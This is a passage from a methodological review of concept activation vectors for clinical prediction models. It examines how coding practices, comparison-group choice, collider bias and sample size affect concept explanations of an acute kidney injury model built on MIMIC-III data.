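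Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, confirmed this by following the German cases from chart to code. Doctors had named sepsis in the chart in only 49.8% of the 1,310 severe cases. Coders then assigned the severe sepsis code to 56.2% of the named cases and 5.5% of the unnamed ones, or 30.7% overall. (Schwarzkopf and colleagues report 34.4% for the same cases.) Sicker patients were more likely to have their sepsis named and to have it coded, while patients whose sepsis came from pneumonia were less likely to have it named.

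The difference in kidney dysfunction would be especially damaging to an explanation of an AKI model. Kidney dysfunction was present in 61.1% of the coded cases and 30.3% of the uncoded ones, and dialysis or a similar treatment was given in 37.6% of the coded cases and 11.0% of the uncoded ones. A "sepsis" vector built from these codes would therefore partly separate patients with failing kidneys from everyone else. It could show a strong influence on predicted AKI even if the model had learned nothing about infection.

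Codes also depend on the hospital and on money. Across the ten hospitals, the sensitivity of the sepsis codes ranged from 10.7% to 58.5%, so the same rule would select different kinds of patients at different hospitals. *Step-by-step causal analysis* gives the example that patients who receive albumin, an expensive fluid, are more likely to get a sepsis billing code than equally sick patients on cheaper fluids. Japanese hospitals rarely code AKI, and Sato and colleagues suggest this is partly because they lack a financial incentive and partly because many injuries heal before doctors write the discharge summary.

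AKI codes are more sensitive in other datasets, though not reliably. The consensus statement on AKI data cites a review of American and Canadian datasets in which the codes' median sensitivity was 29%, with a range of 15% to 81%. Mincu and colleagues were right to define AKI by creatinine instead.

All of these figures depend on the definition the rule is tested against. *Agreement of claims-based methods for identifying sepsis with clinical criteria* tested the rule that combines infection and organ failure codes against two clinical definitions of sepsis in the same patients. The rule's sensitivity was 53% against a definition based on SOFA, a score for organ failure, and 60% against one designed for electronic records.

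### When the care itself is informative

A doctor's decision to order a test can predict outcomes even without the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, having had the test was associated with survival three years later. The timing of the order predicted survival better than the result in 118 of the 174 tests for which either was a useful predictor.

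One example is the white blood cell count, which often rises with infection. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 91.4% for patients with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient. Part of the difference came from the setting, because most early-morning tests are for hospital inpatients, but a difference remained after adjusting for this.

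Later work found similar effects in models with many inputs. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained networks on demographic details and hospital charges from the first day of 42.9 million admissions. The charges show what staff did but contain no test results. The networks predicted death in hospital with an area under the curve of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records from other hospitals. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, adding only whether someone had ordered laboratory tests raised a warning score's performance from 0.831 to 0.849.

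The evidence closest to the AKI model comes from *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* (Shi, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025), which used MIMIC-III itself. A model given only how often staff took measurements and how many hours had none predicted death in intensive care within 12 hours with an area under the curve of 0.76. A model given the measured values reached 0.85, and one given both reached 0.86, so most of the information in the measurement pattern is also in the values. This overlap makes the problem harder for a CAV, because a direction that tracks a patient's illness may lie close to one that tracks the staff's attention.

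The AKI model's inputs include hourly markers for what staff measured, so it can use such patterns directly. The AKI rule may itself create a difference in testing between the two groups. A concept patient needs at least two creatinine results, one normal and one high, while a comparison patient needs only one. The concept window ends when the patient reaches stage 2, presumably in the hour of the result that revealed it. The comparison window ends at a random hour, which will usually have no creatinine result. A classifier trained on the final hour could therefore separate many of these patients by whether a result is present, without using its value.

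The time of day could add to this. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that staff usually draw blood early in the morning so the results are ready for doctors' rounds. New AKI diagnoses would then cluster in the morning, along with whatever else staff routinely do at that time. The review also describes a daily rhythm in the glucose of critically ill patients that came at least partly from testing the sicker patients more often, though researchers first thought it was biological.

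Sex has the shortest chain of the four concepts, because staff record it once and it needs no test or diagnosis. Mincu and colleagues tested it because the earlier AKI model whose design they had borrowed performed worse for women, but they did not give it to their own model as an input. A classifier could therefore separate women from men by their activations only if other entries in the record differed between them. Some of these entries reflect the body, such as creatinine, which tends to be higher in people with more muscle. Others reflect care, such as how often staff take a patient's temperature. Shi and colleagues estimate that men had an average of 12.2 temperature measurements in the first 24 hours and women 11.3, after adjusting for severity of illness and other characteristics. Even if every patient's sex were labeled correctly, the labels would not show which of these differences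 the vector represented.

### Concepts from labelled heart recordings

Researchers who work with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, can skip many of these steps. In *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) applied TCAV to AiTiALVSD, a commercial network that uses a ten-second ECG to detect a weakly pumping heart. The network had an area under the curve of 0.919 in 681 patients, with ultrasound measurements as the reference.

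They took their concepts from the PhysioNet Challenge 2021, a public collection of ECGs with diagnostic labels. They formed nine sets from 26 labels, all findings that other research had linked to heart failure. One set combines atrial fibrillation with atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder. Another combines "abnormal T wave" with "T wave inversion".

A label such as left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, describes a pattern a cardiologist can point to in the ECG recording. The label doesn't depend on a treatment decision and isn't an input to the network. The network processes the whole recording at once, so there is no time window to choose. In these respects, ECG concept sets are more like sets of striped photographs than sets defined by lists of antibiotics.

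In the first of the network's four blocks of layers, the TCAV scores were high, at 0.984 for left bundle branch block, 0.974 for atrial fibrillation and flutter, and 0.816 for left axis deviation, a shift in the direction of the heart's electrical activity. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model agrees with medical knowledge.

Lee and colleagues still had to make choices about their labels. Left and right bundle branch block are conduction disorders, so the "conduction disorder" set may share recordings with both. Some patients have several findings at once, and a vector for one may partly represent another. They compared the nine sets with random ones, but not with a recognised ECG finding that should be unrelated to heart failure. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the network responds to each of the nine findings or to abnormal ECGs in general. Even when the labels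 are accurate, the recordings in a set may have more in common than the labelled finding.

### Writing the definition down

Published definitions are often too vague to check. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, a 2026 review, found that several studies did not clearly report how they defined their predictors or when staff had recorded them. It warns that codes without times may include treatment for the infection the model is supposed to predict. Long (2026), in *Capturing clinical heterogeneity*, also warns that when a computer sorts patients into groups, the groups can reflect where the data came from rather than how the patients differ.

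Sato and colleagues give a good example of a complete definition. They required a creatinine result from 7 to 365 days before surgery and another within two days after it. The baseline was the average of the outpatient results from the period before surgery. They excluded patients who had a kidney transplant, were already on dialysis or had very poor kidney function. They then repeated the analysis with four alternative definitions, including a different baseline and a wider set of codes, and the results hardly changed.

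A similar account of the antibiotic concept would have to fill several gaps:

| Part of the definition | What Mincu and colleagues give | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 18 drugs in the text, 36 in the supplement | Dose, route and length of treatment; whether an order is enough |
| Window | The 24 hours before AKI | The longest interval between the drug and AKI |
| Exclusions | Abnormal kidney function at the start | Drugs given to prevent infection; drugs that harm the kidneys |
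| Validation | A clinician's assessment of the concepts and results | The share of each group with an infection, according to their charts |

The definition should also specify which patients' data the researchers used to build the vector. Mincu and colleagues mention the validation set in two passages and the training set in another.

A stricter rule might require intravenous treatment for at least three days and a blood culture within a day of the first dose, and exclude gentamicin, vancomycin and the other drugs that affect the kidneys or creatinine. It would select fewer patients and probably favour the sicker ones, as the sepsis codes did. Mincu and colleagues had only 65 patients in each group for one version of the NSAID vector, so a strict rule could leave too few to train on. The choice between the rules depends on the measured PPV of each and the number of patients it selects.

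Measuring the PPV takes a chart review, and Schwarzkopf and colleagues show how to do one. In each hospital, two doctors independently judged 40 randomly chosen cases before the main review began. Their agreement on severe sepsis was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, well above the target of 0.6. The reviewers did not see the hospital's billing codes, though some charts contained codes. For a concept vector, a smaller review would be enough. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen concept patients have an infection, the true share is probably between about 72% and 88%. The reviewers should check the comparison group the same way, without knowing which group a patient belongs to.

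MIMIC-III makes such a review possible because it includes the free-text notes that Mincu and colleagues kept out of their model. The reviewers would have to apply clinical criteria to the whole chart, not just search for the word "sepsis", because the German doctors had left that word out in half of the severe cases.

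## Choosing the patients who lack the concept

A chart review can show how many patients in the concept group have an infection, but not what the CAV represents, because the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the concept group from the comparison group. For the same concept group, an "infection" vector may mostly represent severe illness if the comparison patients come from the whole hospital. Using uninfected patients who are equally ill largely removes the effect of severity.

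### Random and related comparison groups

The basic method of Kim and colleagues uses random counterexamples. For closely related concepts, such as brown and black hair, they also proposed relative CAVs, where the classifier separates examples of one concept from those of the other. Both groups contain hair, so the vector should represent little about hair in general. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) describes a relative CAV as pointing from the examples of one concept to those of the other, so swapping the groups reverses it. The comparison group can also combine several related concepts, such as dots and meshes when the concept is stripes. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), Pfau, Young and colleagues define every concept against all the others in its set.

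Choosing these patients at random adds noise, because each draw produces a slightly different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the vector's variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. As N grows, the vector settles on a fixed direction, but that direction still depends on the population the examples come from.

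*Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) illustrates this with atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in two chest X-ray datasets. Within each dataset, single vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.27 and 0.22, respectively. Averaging several vectors removed most of the noise, raising both figures to about 0.97. Yet the similarity between the two datasets' averaged vectors was only 0.41. The concept examples also differed between the datasets, so the comparison groups may explain only part of the difference between the averaged vectors.

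*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) changed only the comparison group. It studied a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs, and built vectors for features that experts had labelled as regular, irregular or absent. With random photographs as the comparison, the classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time. With photographs labelled "absent", they were right 60–75% of the time, but the vectors for the regular and irregular forms of a feature were often more similar to each other than to any other vector. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels, and zero or less with all the others. This pattern did not appear with random photographs. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared comparison group caused it, and conclude that neither set of vectors supports a meaningful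 score.

This result is expected because photographs with regular or irregular vessels all show vessels, while the "absent" photographs do not. Both vectors can therefore represent visible vessels. A vector for regularity would need regular vessels in one group and irregular vessels in the other.

### How Mincu and colleagues matched their groups

Mincu and colleagues chose a related comparison group for most of their concepts. They call "nephrotoxicity" a relative concept because it contrasts NSAIDs with everything else that causes or accompanies AKI. The comparison for the AKI concept is broader, so its vector can include anything that tends to accompany kidney injury.

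They then matched the groups on five features: age, gender, length of hospital stay, time from admission to AKI (or to the chosen end hour for patients without AKI), and death in hospital. Each patient becomes a list of five numbers. Standardising a number means subtracting that feature's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts years and days on a common scale. The L1 distance between two patients is the sum of the absolute differences across the five features.

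Suppose the standard deviation is 16 years for age, eight days for length of stay and four days for time to AKI. If a candidate is four years older than a concept patient, stays two days longer and develops AKI one day later, each difference adds 0.25, for a distance of 0.75. Differences in yes-or-no features add much more. If half of the patients are women, a difference in gender adds 2, as much as a 32-year difference in age. If 10% of patients die in hospital, a difference in death adds about 3.3, as much as 53 years. The procedure therefore gives the most weight to matching deaths, although Mincu and colleagues don't discuss this weighting. For the sex concept, matching on gender has no effect, because every pair differs in gender by the same amount.

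The Munkres algorithm chooses the pairs with the smallest total distance. Suppose patient P is at distance 1 from candidate A and 2 from candidate B, while patient Q is at distance 1.5 from A and 5 from B. Pairing P with A, the nearer candidate, leaves Q with B, for a total of 6. Pairing P with B and Q with A gives a total of 3.5. The algorithm finds the best available pairs even when none is close, and the paper doesn't give a maximum distance or the remaining differences between the groups.

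### What the difference between the groups contains

A simple model shows what remains in the vector after matching. Suppose the defining item, such as an NSAID entry, shifts a layer's activations by a fixed vector $u$, and each other condition $j$, such as sepsis or recent surgery, shifts them by its own vector $u_j$. The activations of patient $i$ are

$$a_i=b+r_i u+\sum_j z_{ij}u_j+e_i$$

Here $b$ is a common starting point, $r_i$ is 1 if the record contains the defining item and 0 otherwise, $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the patient has condition $j$, and $e_i$ is noise that averages to zero in both groups. Everyone in the concept group has the item and no one in the comparison group does. If $p_j^{+}$ and $p_j^{-}$ are the shares of the two groups with condition $j$, subtracting the group averages gives

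$$\bar a^{+}-\bar a^{-}=u+\sum_j\left(p_j^{+}-p_j^{-}\right)u_j$$

The vector contains the item's own effect in full, plus the effect of every other condition, weighted by how much more common that condition is in the concept group than in the comparison group. If 60% of the concept group and 20% of the comparison group are on a ventilator, the vector includes 0.4 times the ventilator effect. Conditions that are equally common in both groups cancel out, while those more common in the comparison group enter with a minus sign, so the vector points away from them.

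In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) recommend using this difference of averages as the CAV, which they call a pattern-CAV. Mincu and colleagues use the weights of a linear classifier, which usually point in a somewhat different direction. These weights tilt away from directions in which patients vary a lot, even when that variation is unrelated to the concept, because this separates the groups better. In controlled image datasets where the true direction was known, pattern-CAVs were closer to it, while classifier weights separated the examples better. The formula therefore shows which differences a classifier can learn from, but not exactly how much weight it gives each one.

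Using averages does not remove conditions that are more common in one group. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) started from pattern-CAVs for photographs of celebrities. They found that features that often occur together, such as beards and neckties, had similar vectors, while features that rarely do had opposing ones. They retrained the vectors with a penalty on any pair that was not at right angles, which made them almost perpendicular with little loss of separation. However, this method needs labels for all the other concepts, which hospital records often lack. Infection and sepsis also overlap medically, so making their vectors perpendicular could remove a real relationship between them.

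### When both groups end in kidney injury

The NSAID rule requires AKI in both groups, which can make another cause of AKI more common in one group than in the other, even if it was equally common in both before. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 patients receive an NSAID and 20% have sepsis, independently of each other, and that NSAIDs and sepsis each always cause AKI and nothing else does.

Of the 200 patients who receive an NSAID, 40 also have sepsis. All 200 develop AKI and enter the concept group, so 20% of that group has sepsis. Among the 800 without an NSAID, only the 160 with sepsis develop AKI. They form the comparison group, and 100% of it has sepsis. The AKI terms cancel, and the difference of averages is

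$$u_{\text{NSAID}}+(0.2-1.0)\,u_{\text{sepsis}}=u_{\text{NSAID}}-0.8\,u_{\text{sepsis}}$$

The "NSAID" vector therefore also points away from sepsis, which affects both scores. Suppose the two effects are equally long and at right angles. A patient whose activations move exactly in the NSAID direction has a presence score of 0.78. A patient who has never had an NSAID but is recovering from sepsis scores 0.62, because their activations move away from the sepsis direction. The sensitivity is proportional to the model's response to NSAIDs minus 0.8 times its response to sepsis. If the response to sepsis is more than 1.25 times the response to NSAIDs, the sensitivity is negative, even though NSAIDs raise the predicted risk.

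Mincu and colleagues found that the NSAID concept had only a small effect on the predictions. They suggest that the vector may not represent NSAIDs properly or that the model may make little use of them. If the vector missed the NSAID direction, cancellation by other causes of AKI could explain why.

Epidemiologists call this collider bias, where a "collider" is a common effect of two causes. *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research* gives the example of smoking, a known risk factor for rheumatoid arthritis. Studies of people who already have the disease have found no link between smoking and the disease's progression, or even an inverse one. Collider bias is one possible explanation, and an anti-inflammatory effect of nicotine is another. Hospital patients are a selected group even before anyone writes a rule for choosing among them. *Causal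 inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that restricting a study to hospital patients can create negative associations between risk factors that are unrelated in the general population. Balancing the five matched features does not fix this, because sepsis is not one of them.

The size of the bias depends on how the causes combine. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, write the probability of selection $S$, given two causes $X$ and $Y$, as

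$$\log P(S=1\mid X,Y)=\delta_0+\delta_1X+\delta_2Y+\delta_3XY$$

Selecting only patients with $S=1$ multiplies the odds ratio between the causes by $e^{\delta_3}$. If the risks multiply, $\delta_3$ is zero and the odds ratio doesn't change.

Suppose the risk of AKI is 10% with neither cause, 20% with an NSAID alone and 40% with sepsis alone. If the risks multiply, patients with both have a risk of 80%, sepsis affects 50% of each AKI group, and the vector contains no sepsis term. If the risks add instead, patients with both have a risk of 50%, and sepsis affects 38.5% of the NSAID group and 50% of the comparison group. The vector then tilts away from sepsis, but much less than in the extreme example. Nobody has measured which pattern holds in the AKI study's data. Doctors may also avoid giving NSAIDs to septic patients, which would add to the tilt.

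Mincu and colleagues had a good reason to require AKI in both groups. If patients who receive NSAIDs develop AKI more often, choosing the groups without regard to AKI would produce a vector that partly represents AKI. Because the model predicts AKI, that vector would probably have a positive sensitivity whether or not the model used NSAIDs.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this error with images of a single coloured bar. The researchers trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, using images in which 90% of the vertical bars were green and 90% of the horizontal bars were red. The network learned to ignore colour, and its answer stayed the same when they changed only the colour of a bar. TCAV still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. If the two classes are equally large, 90% of the green bars and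 10% of the red ones are vertical, so a "green" vector contains 0.8 of the effect of being vertical.

Another option Mincu and colleagues mention is to give both groups the same proportion of patients with AKI. The table compares the choices for the extreme example and for the milder one in which the risks add. Each figure is the share of the NSAID group minus the share of the comparison group, in percentage points.

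| Outcome required in both groups | Extreme example | Milder example |
|---|---|---|
| All have AKI | Sepsis −80, AKI 0 | Sepsis −11.5, AKI 0 |
| No requirement | Sepsis 0, AKI +80 | Sepsis 0, AKI +10 |
| Half have AKI | Impossible | Sepsis −6.2, AKI 0 |
| None have AKI | Impossible | Sepsis −0.8, AKI 0 |

In the milder example, leaving out patients with AKI almost removes the sepsis term. But the concept group would then contain only patients whose kidneys tolerated the drug, so the vector could represent NSAID use but would be unlikely to represent nephrotoxicity. The same check is also possible for outcomes in heart recordings.

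Another solution is to keep AKI in both groups and match on sepsis as well. In the extreme example, every comparison patient is septic, so only the 40 septic patients in the NSAID group would have a match. The researcher would also need reliable rules for identifying sepsis, surgery, low blood pressure and the other common causes of AKI, and would have to match on each of them.

### Matching on later events and matching too closely

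Two of the five matched features, length of stay and death in hospital, are known only after the patient has received the NSAID or antibiotic and developed AKI. Matching on them can distort the comparison in the same way as selecting on AKI.

Suppose 30% of the antibiotic group die, many of them from sepsis, while 10% of the possible comparison patients die. To match the death rates, the algorithm has to pick more comparison patients who died of something else, such as bleeding or heart failure. Those conditions become more common in the comparison group, so the "antibiotics" vector points away from them.

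One could still argue for matching on death, because it is a rough measure of how ill the patients were. Without this matching, the vector might just separate sicker patients from healthier ones. Measures taken before the first dose, such as blood pressure or the need for a ventilator, would work better because the treatment cannot have affected them.

Matching too closely causes a different problem, which epidemiologists call overmatching. *Selecting Controls for Assessing Interaction in Nested Case-control Studies* describes the extreme case, in which people are matched on the exposure itself, such as radiation. The groups then no longer differ in that exposure, so researchers can't estimate its main effect. *The curse of dimensionality* describes a similar problem when the matching variables nearly determine the exposure.

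When a concept is defined by a proxy, overmatching can remove the concept and leave only the proxy. Suppose a researcher matches patients given antibiotics with others who have the same temperature, white cell count and blood culture results. Infection is then about equally common in both groups, so its term in the formula is close to zero. If every other condition also matches, only $u$ remains, which is the effect of the antibiotic entry itself. The resulting vector is a feature detector, which responds only to the recorded item. Matching for this concept should keep the difference in infection and remove differences in other factors, such as age, surgery and ventilation.

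Which features to match on depends on the purpose of the vector. A vector for NSAID use should contain only the effect of the drug, so it makes sense to match on infection. If a vector uses antibiotics as a sign of infection, the patients with and without the concept need to differ in infection. Not matching at all can be worse. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* reports that when a factor is linked to both exposure and outcome, matching on it biases a simple estimate towards no effect, but choosing controls at random produces a larger bias in the opposite direction.

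These choices leave users a lot of freedom. Mincu and colleagues warn that a missed confounding factor can produce a significant CAV, and that users might keep adjusting the procedure until the concept they expect appears. Choosing the comparison group before computing any scores would reduce the risk of such adjustment. To address confounding, researchers could publish the share of patients in each group with sepsis, recent surgery, ventilation and other common conditions, so that readers could see which terms of the formula are likely to matter.

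### Propensity scores, optimal transport and generated records

Mincu and colleagues suggest several alternatives to their matching, including matching on a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a patient receives a treatment given their earlier history. This can use far more of the record than matching on five features. It suits the NSAID concept, where the drug itself is of interest. For antibiotics, the best predictors of treatment are probably signs of infection, so a good propensity score could cause the overmatching just described. Propensity matching also can't correct for anything missing from the record, or for the later requirement that every patient develop AKI.

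Optimal transport finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. The Munkres algorithm solves a simple case, pairing equal numbers of patients so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. A more general version could match one concept patient to a weighted mixture of several comparison patients, which helps when no single candidate is close. The user still has to choose the features and their weights, so optimal transport does not prevent matching on the wrong features.

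Generated counterfactuals would replace the comparison patients with altered versions of the concept patients. Goyal and colleagues define the causal effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}=E[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-E[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

Here $I$ is the image, and $do$ means setting the concept while everything else stays the same. They produce the pairs of images with a generative network, but caution that it can learn the same correlations that distort TCAV's results. It might, for example, add cars when asked for bicycles. Mincu and colleagues expected generating such pairs to be even harder for health records, because each hour has tens of thousands of entries.

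Newer models can generate patient records in large numbers. Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, trained one on more than 400 million entries from over 300,000 patients at a Tokyo hospital. They took 195 COVID-19 admissions from 2023, changed the patient's age, creatinine or C-reactive protein (CRP, a marker of inflammation), and simulated the next seven days 256 times for each change. Higher CRP led to more simulated deaths and more use of the antiviral drug remdesivir. Higher creatinine led to more deaths and less remdesivir, which doctors used cautiously in patients with poor kidney function. Greater age led to more deaths but had no consistent effect on remdesivir use or long stays, both of which the researchers had expected to increase.

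Akagi and colleagues could check only whether the results moved in the expected direction, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient with a different CRP. Their model may also have learned that patients with high CRP tend to die, but not what CRP itself changes. *Intervention-Conditioned Counterfactual Human Digital Twin Generator* (2026) adds a check based on propensity scores, which counts how many simulated patients receive a treatment that would be very unlikely for someone with their history. Most simulated patients passed, which suggests that their treatments are realistic, but not that their outcomes are correct.

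For a CAV, it is hard to decide what to change in the record. Deleting only the antibiotic entry would isolate the effect of that entry. To remove the infection, the generator would also have to change the fever, the white cell count, the blood culture and perhaps the decision to order the culture, while leaving the patient's other illnesses unchanged.

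## What happens when the two groups barely separate

Any two groups of patients yield a CAV, so the first evidence that a layer encodes a concept is the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples. Mincu and colleagues report accuracies ranging from chance level to about 90% for all four hospital concepts.

### Results for the four hospital concepts

The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. The third column gives the numbers of examples with and without the concept. Each example is a single hour, except in the rows with one point per patient.

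| Concept | Data for the vector | Examples | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKI | Last 12 hours | 317 / 306 | 87.0 | 80.2 | 75.6 |
| AKI | Last 24 hours | 599 / 572 | 88.5 | 82.0 | 76.2 |
| AKI | Hour of AKI (one point) | 81 / 80 | 91.2 | 87.0 | 80.8 |
| AKI | Difference (one point) | 81 / 80 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 75.0 |
| NSAIDs | Last 24 hours | 480 / 472 | 79.6 | 66.5 | 60.3 |
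| NSAIDs | From drug to AKI | 503 / 470 | 82.9 | 70.7 | 65.7 |
| NSAIDs | Difference (one point) | 65 / 65 | 75.2 | 72.2 | 67.9 |
| Antibiotics | Last 24 hours | Not given | 61.0 | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| Sex | Admission to AKI | 500 / 500 | 52.0 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| Sex | Last 12 hours | 500 / 500 | 49.5 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| Sex | Last 24 hours | 500 / 500 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 50.6 |

The AKI groups separate best, as they should, because the concept is nearly the same as the outcome the model predicts. The NSAID groups separate fairly well in the first layer and poorly in the third. The antibiotic groups separate poorly everywhere, and the sex classifiers do no better than guessing. (For sex, the main text gives a wider range, 47% to 59%, perhaps because it covers individual resamples.)

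Accuracy for AKI falls towards the output, which is odd because the last layer should be the most closely related to AKI. In the artificial data, accuracy mostly rose with depth. The fall may be because the first layer keeps more detail about individual entries, while the third keeps mainly what helps to estimate the risk. The model's risk estimates are also imperfect. If the estimates for the two outcomes follow normal distributions of equal width, an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 72%, so a layer that kept only the predicted risk would not separate the groups much better than the third layer does.

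### What the significance test requires

All the AKI, NSAID and antibiotic classifiers passed the test against shuffled labels, and none of the sex classifiers did. Each of the 100 resamples in that test draws as many examples as the original set contains, with replacement, so some examples repeat and about 37% are left out. The classifier trains on the examples drawn, and the ones left out can be used to test it. The 1,000 shuffled results show the range of accuracies to expect when there is nothing to learn.

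Testing on examples left out of training is essential. One version of the NSAID vector used 65 patients in each group. In a layer with 200 activations, a linear classifier can almost always separate 130 patients perfectly, even with random labels. Accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that the layer represents the NSAID concept.

The p-values for sex show how little accuracy a classifier needs to pass the significance test. In the first layer, an accuracy of 51.95% had a p-value of 0.16, so about 16% of the shuffled classifiers did at least as well. If the shuffled results form a bell curve around 50%, its standard deviation is about 2 percentage points, and a classifier needs only about 53% accuracy to pass. With enough examples, even a tiny difference between the groups becomes significant. The p-value below 0.001 for antibiotics means that the difference is unlikely to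 be zero, but a classifier can have that p-value and still be wrong more than a third of the time.

The narrow range also suggests that the researchers shuffled the labels hour by hour. The AKI concept group had about seven hours per stay. At that rate, the 1,000 hours for the sex concept would have come from roughly 135 patients. If a patient's hours tend to fall on the same side of the boundary, chance differences between patients could move the accuracy by about 4 points in either direction. The threshold should then be closer to 57%. The antibiotic and NSAID classifiers still exceed it, but by much less.

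Neighbouring hours could also inflate the accuracy itself. The paper describes the resampling only as "stratified where relevant" and doesn't say whether each patient's hours were kept together. If they weren't, nearly every test hour would have another hour from the same patient in the training data, and the classifier could score well by recognising patients. For a test hour from a patient with seven hours in the data, the chance that the other six are all missing from the training set is about 0.37⁶, or 1 in 400.

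The sex result is indirect evidence that the training and test sets did not share patients. With about 135 patients and 200 activations, a classifier could memorize every patient's sex. If other hours from the same patients had then appeared in the test set, it should have scored well above 50%, especially since all the hours came from the last 12 before AKI, but it did not. Either the researchers kept each patient's hours together, or a patient's activations change more from hour to hour than expected. Future studies can remove this ambiguity by resampling whole patients, shuffling the labels of whole patients, and reporting that they did so.

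### New patients and other hours

Mincu and colleagues also applied the classifiers to patients from the test set. For AKI, accuracy stayed high on the same kinds of hours as in training, so the classifiers had learned more than the identity of the training patients. Accuracy fell when the test covered every hour of the stay. The vector built from the hour of AKI correctly classified only about 30% of the concept group's hours, and the one built from differences about 40%. Mincu and colleagues suspect that both overfitted to the end of the window.

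The labels may also explain the result, because this test counts every hour of a concept patient's stay as "AKI", including the hours when the kidneys still worked normally. If a patient stays for 120 hours and develops AKI at hour 90, a perfect detector of kidney injury would detect no injury for the first 90 hours and score 25%. A result of 30% may therefore mean that the vector represents a state that begins late in the stay, as the concept was intended to.

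Mincu and colleagues chose the 24-hour version of the vector because it was more accurate across all hours. That criterion favours a patient's constant traits, such as chronic kidney disease, over a condition that begins partway through. It would suit the sex concept, but for AKI or infection it would be better to label each hour separately and check whether the classifier's output changes at the right time.

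For NSAIDs, the vectors trained on every step correctly classified about 55–65% of the hours in both groups. Since both groups are above 50%, the classifier does slightly better than guessing. The vectors built from differences gave unstable results. The first layer had reached 80% on held-out examples. The drop from 80% could come from the new patients or the added hours, and only a test on new patients at the original hours would distinguish the two.

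### How weak separation affects the vector

When the groups overlap heavily, the classifier is less accurate, and the estimated CAV can also point in a very different direction from the true difference between the groups. A simplified calculation shows how far off the direction can be.

Suppose a layer has $m$ activations and the two groups' true averages are a distance $d$ apart. Patients vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best possible classifier cuts halfway between the two averages and is right with probability $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$.

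Nobody knows the true averages, so the researcher takes the difference between the averages of $n$ patients per group. Each average has an error with variance $1/n$ in every activation, so the difference has an error with variance $2/n$. Over all $m$ activations, the squared length of the error is about $2m/n$. The error is nearly at right angles to the true direction, because most directions in a large space are. If $\theta$ is the angle between the estimated and true directions, then

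$$\cos^2\theta\approx\frac{d^2}{d^2+2m/n}$$

With 200 activations and 65 patients per group, $2m/n$ is 400/65, or about 6.15. The table shows results for four degrees of separation. The fourth column gives the accuracy the estimated vector would reach on new patients, and the last gives the group size needed for a cosine of 0.72.

| Best possible accuracy | Distance $d$ | Cosine with the true direction | Accuracy on new patients | Patients per group for a cosine of 0.72 |
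|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.56 | 0.72 | 82% | 65 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 0.56 | 68% | 150 |
| 70% | 1.05 | 0.39 | 58% | 390 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.20 | 52% | 1,660 |

A cosine of 0.20 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so most of that vector is noise. Mincu and colleagues' accuracies come from estimated vectors, so they belong in the fourth column. The difference-based NSAID classifiers, with 65 patients per group, were between 68% and 75% accurate, which would correspond to cosines of roughly 0.55 to 0.65.

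The error carries over to conceptual sensitivity. Suppose the model responds to a concept, and the gradient of the risk has a cosine of 0.3 with the true concept direction. If the CAV has a cosine of 0.20 with that direction, the concept contributes 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 to the sensitivity, per unit of gradient length. The noise in the CAV adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Nearly one in five such CAVs would therefore give a negative sensitivity, and the researcher would conclude that the concept lowers the risk. With a cosine of 0.72, this would almost never happen. Adding test patients doesn't correct the error, because every patient's sensitivity is computed with the same CAV.

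Real activations do not vary equally in all directions. If patients differed in only 20 of the 200 dimensions, the same 65 patients would give a cosine of 0.54 instead of 0.20 in the last row. A classifier's weights also behave somewhat differently from a difference of averages. The figures are therefore a rough guide, but the dependence on $d^2$ is important because halving the distance between the groups roughly quadruples the number of patients needed for an equally good vector.

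### How many examples a vector needs

Published advice on sample size comes mostly from work on images, where concepts separate easily. *FastCAV* (2025) varied the number of examples for three image networks, found that accuracy remained high with more than 60 examples, and recommends at least 60 per concept. The NSAID groups just meet that recommendation. By the calculation above, 60 patients per group would be about enough for a concept that the best classifier could identify 90% of the time, but far too few for one it could identify 60% of the time.

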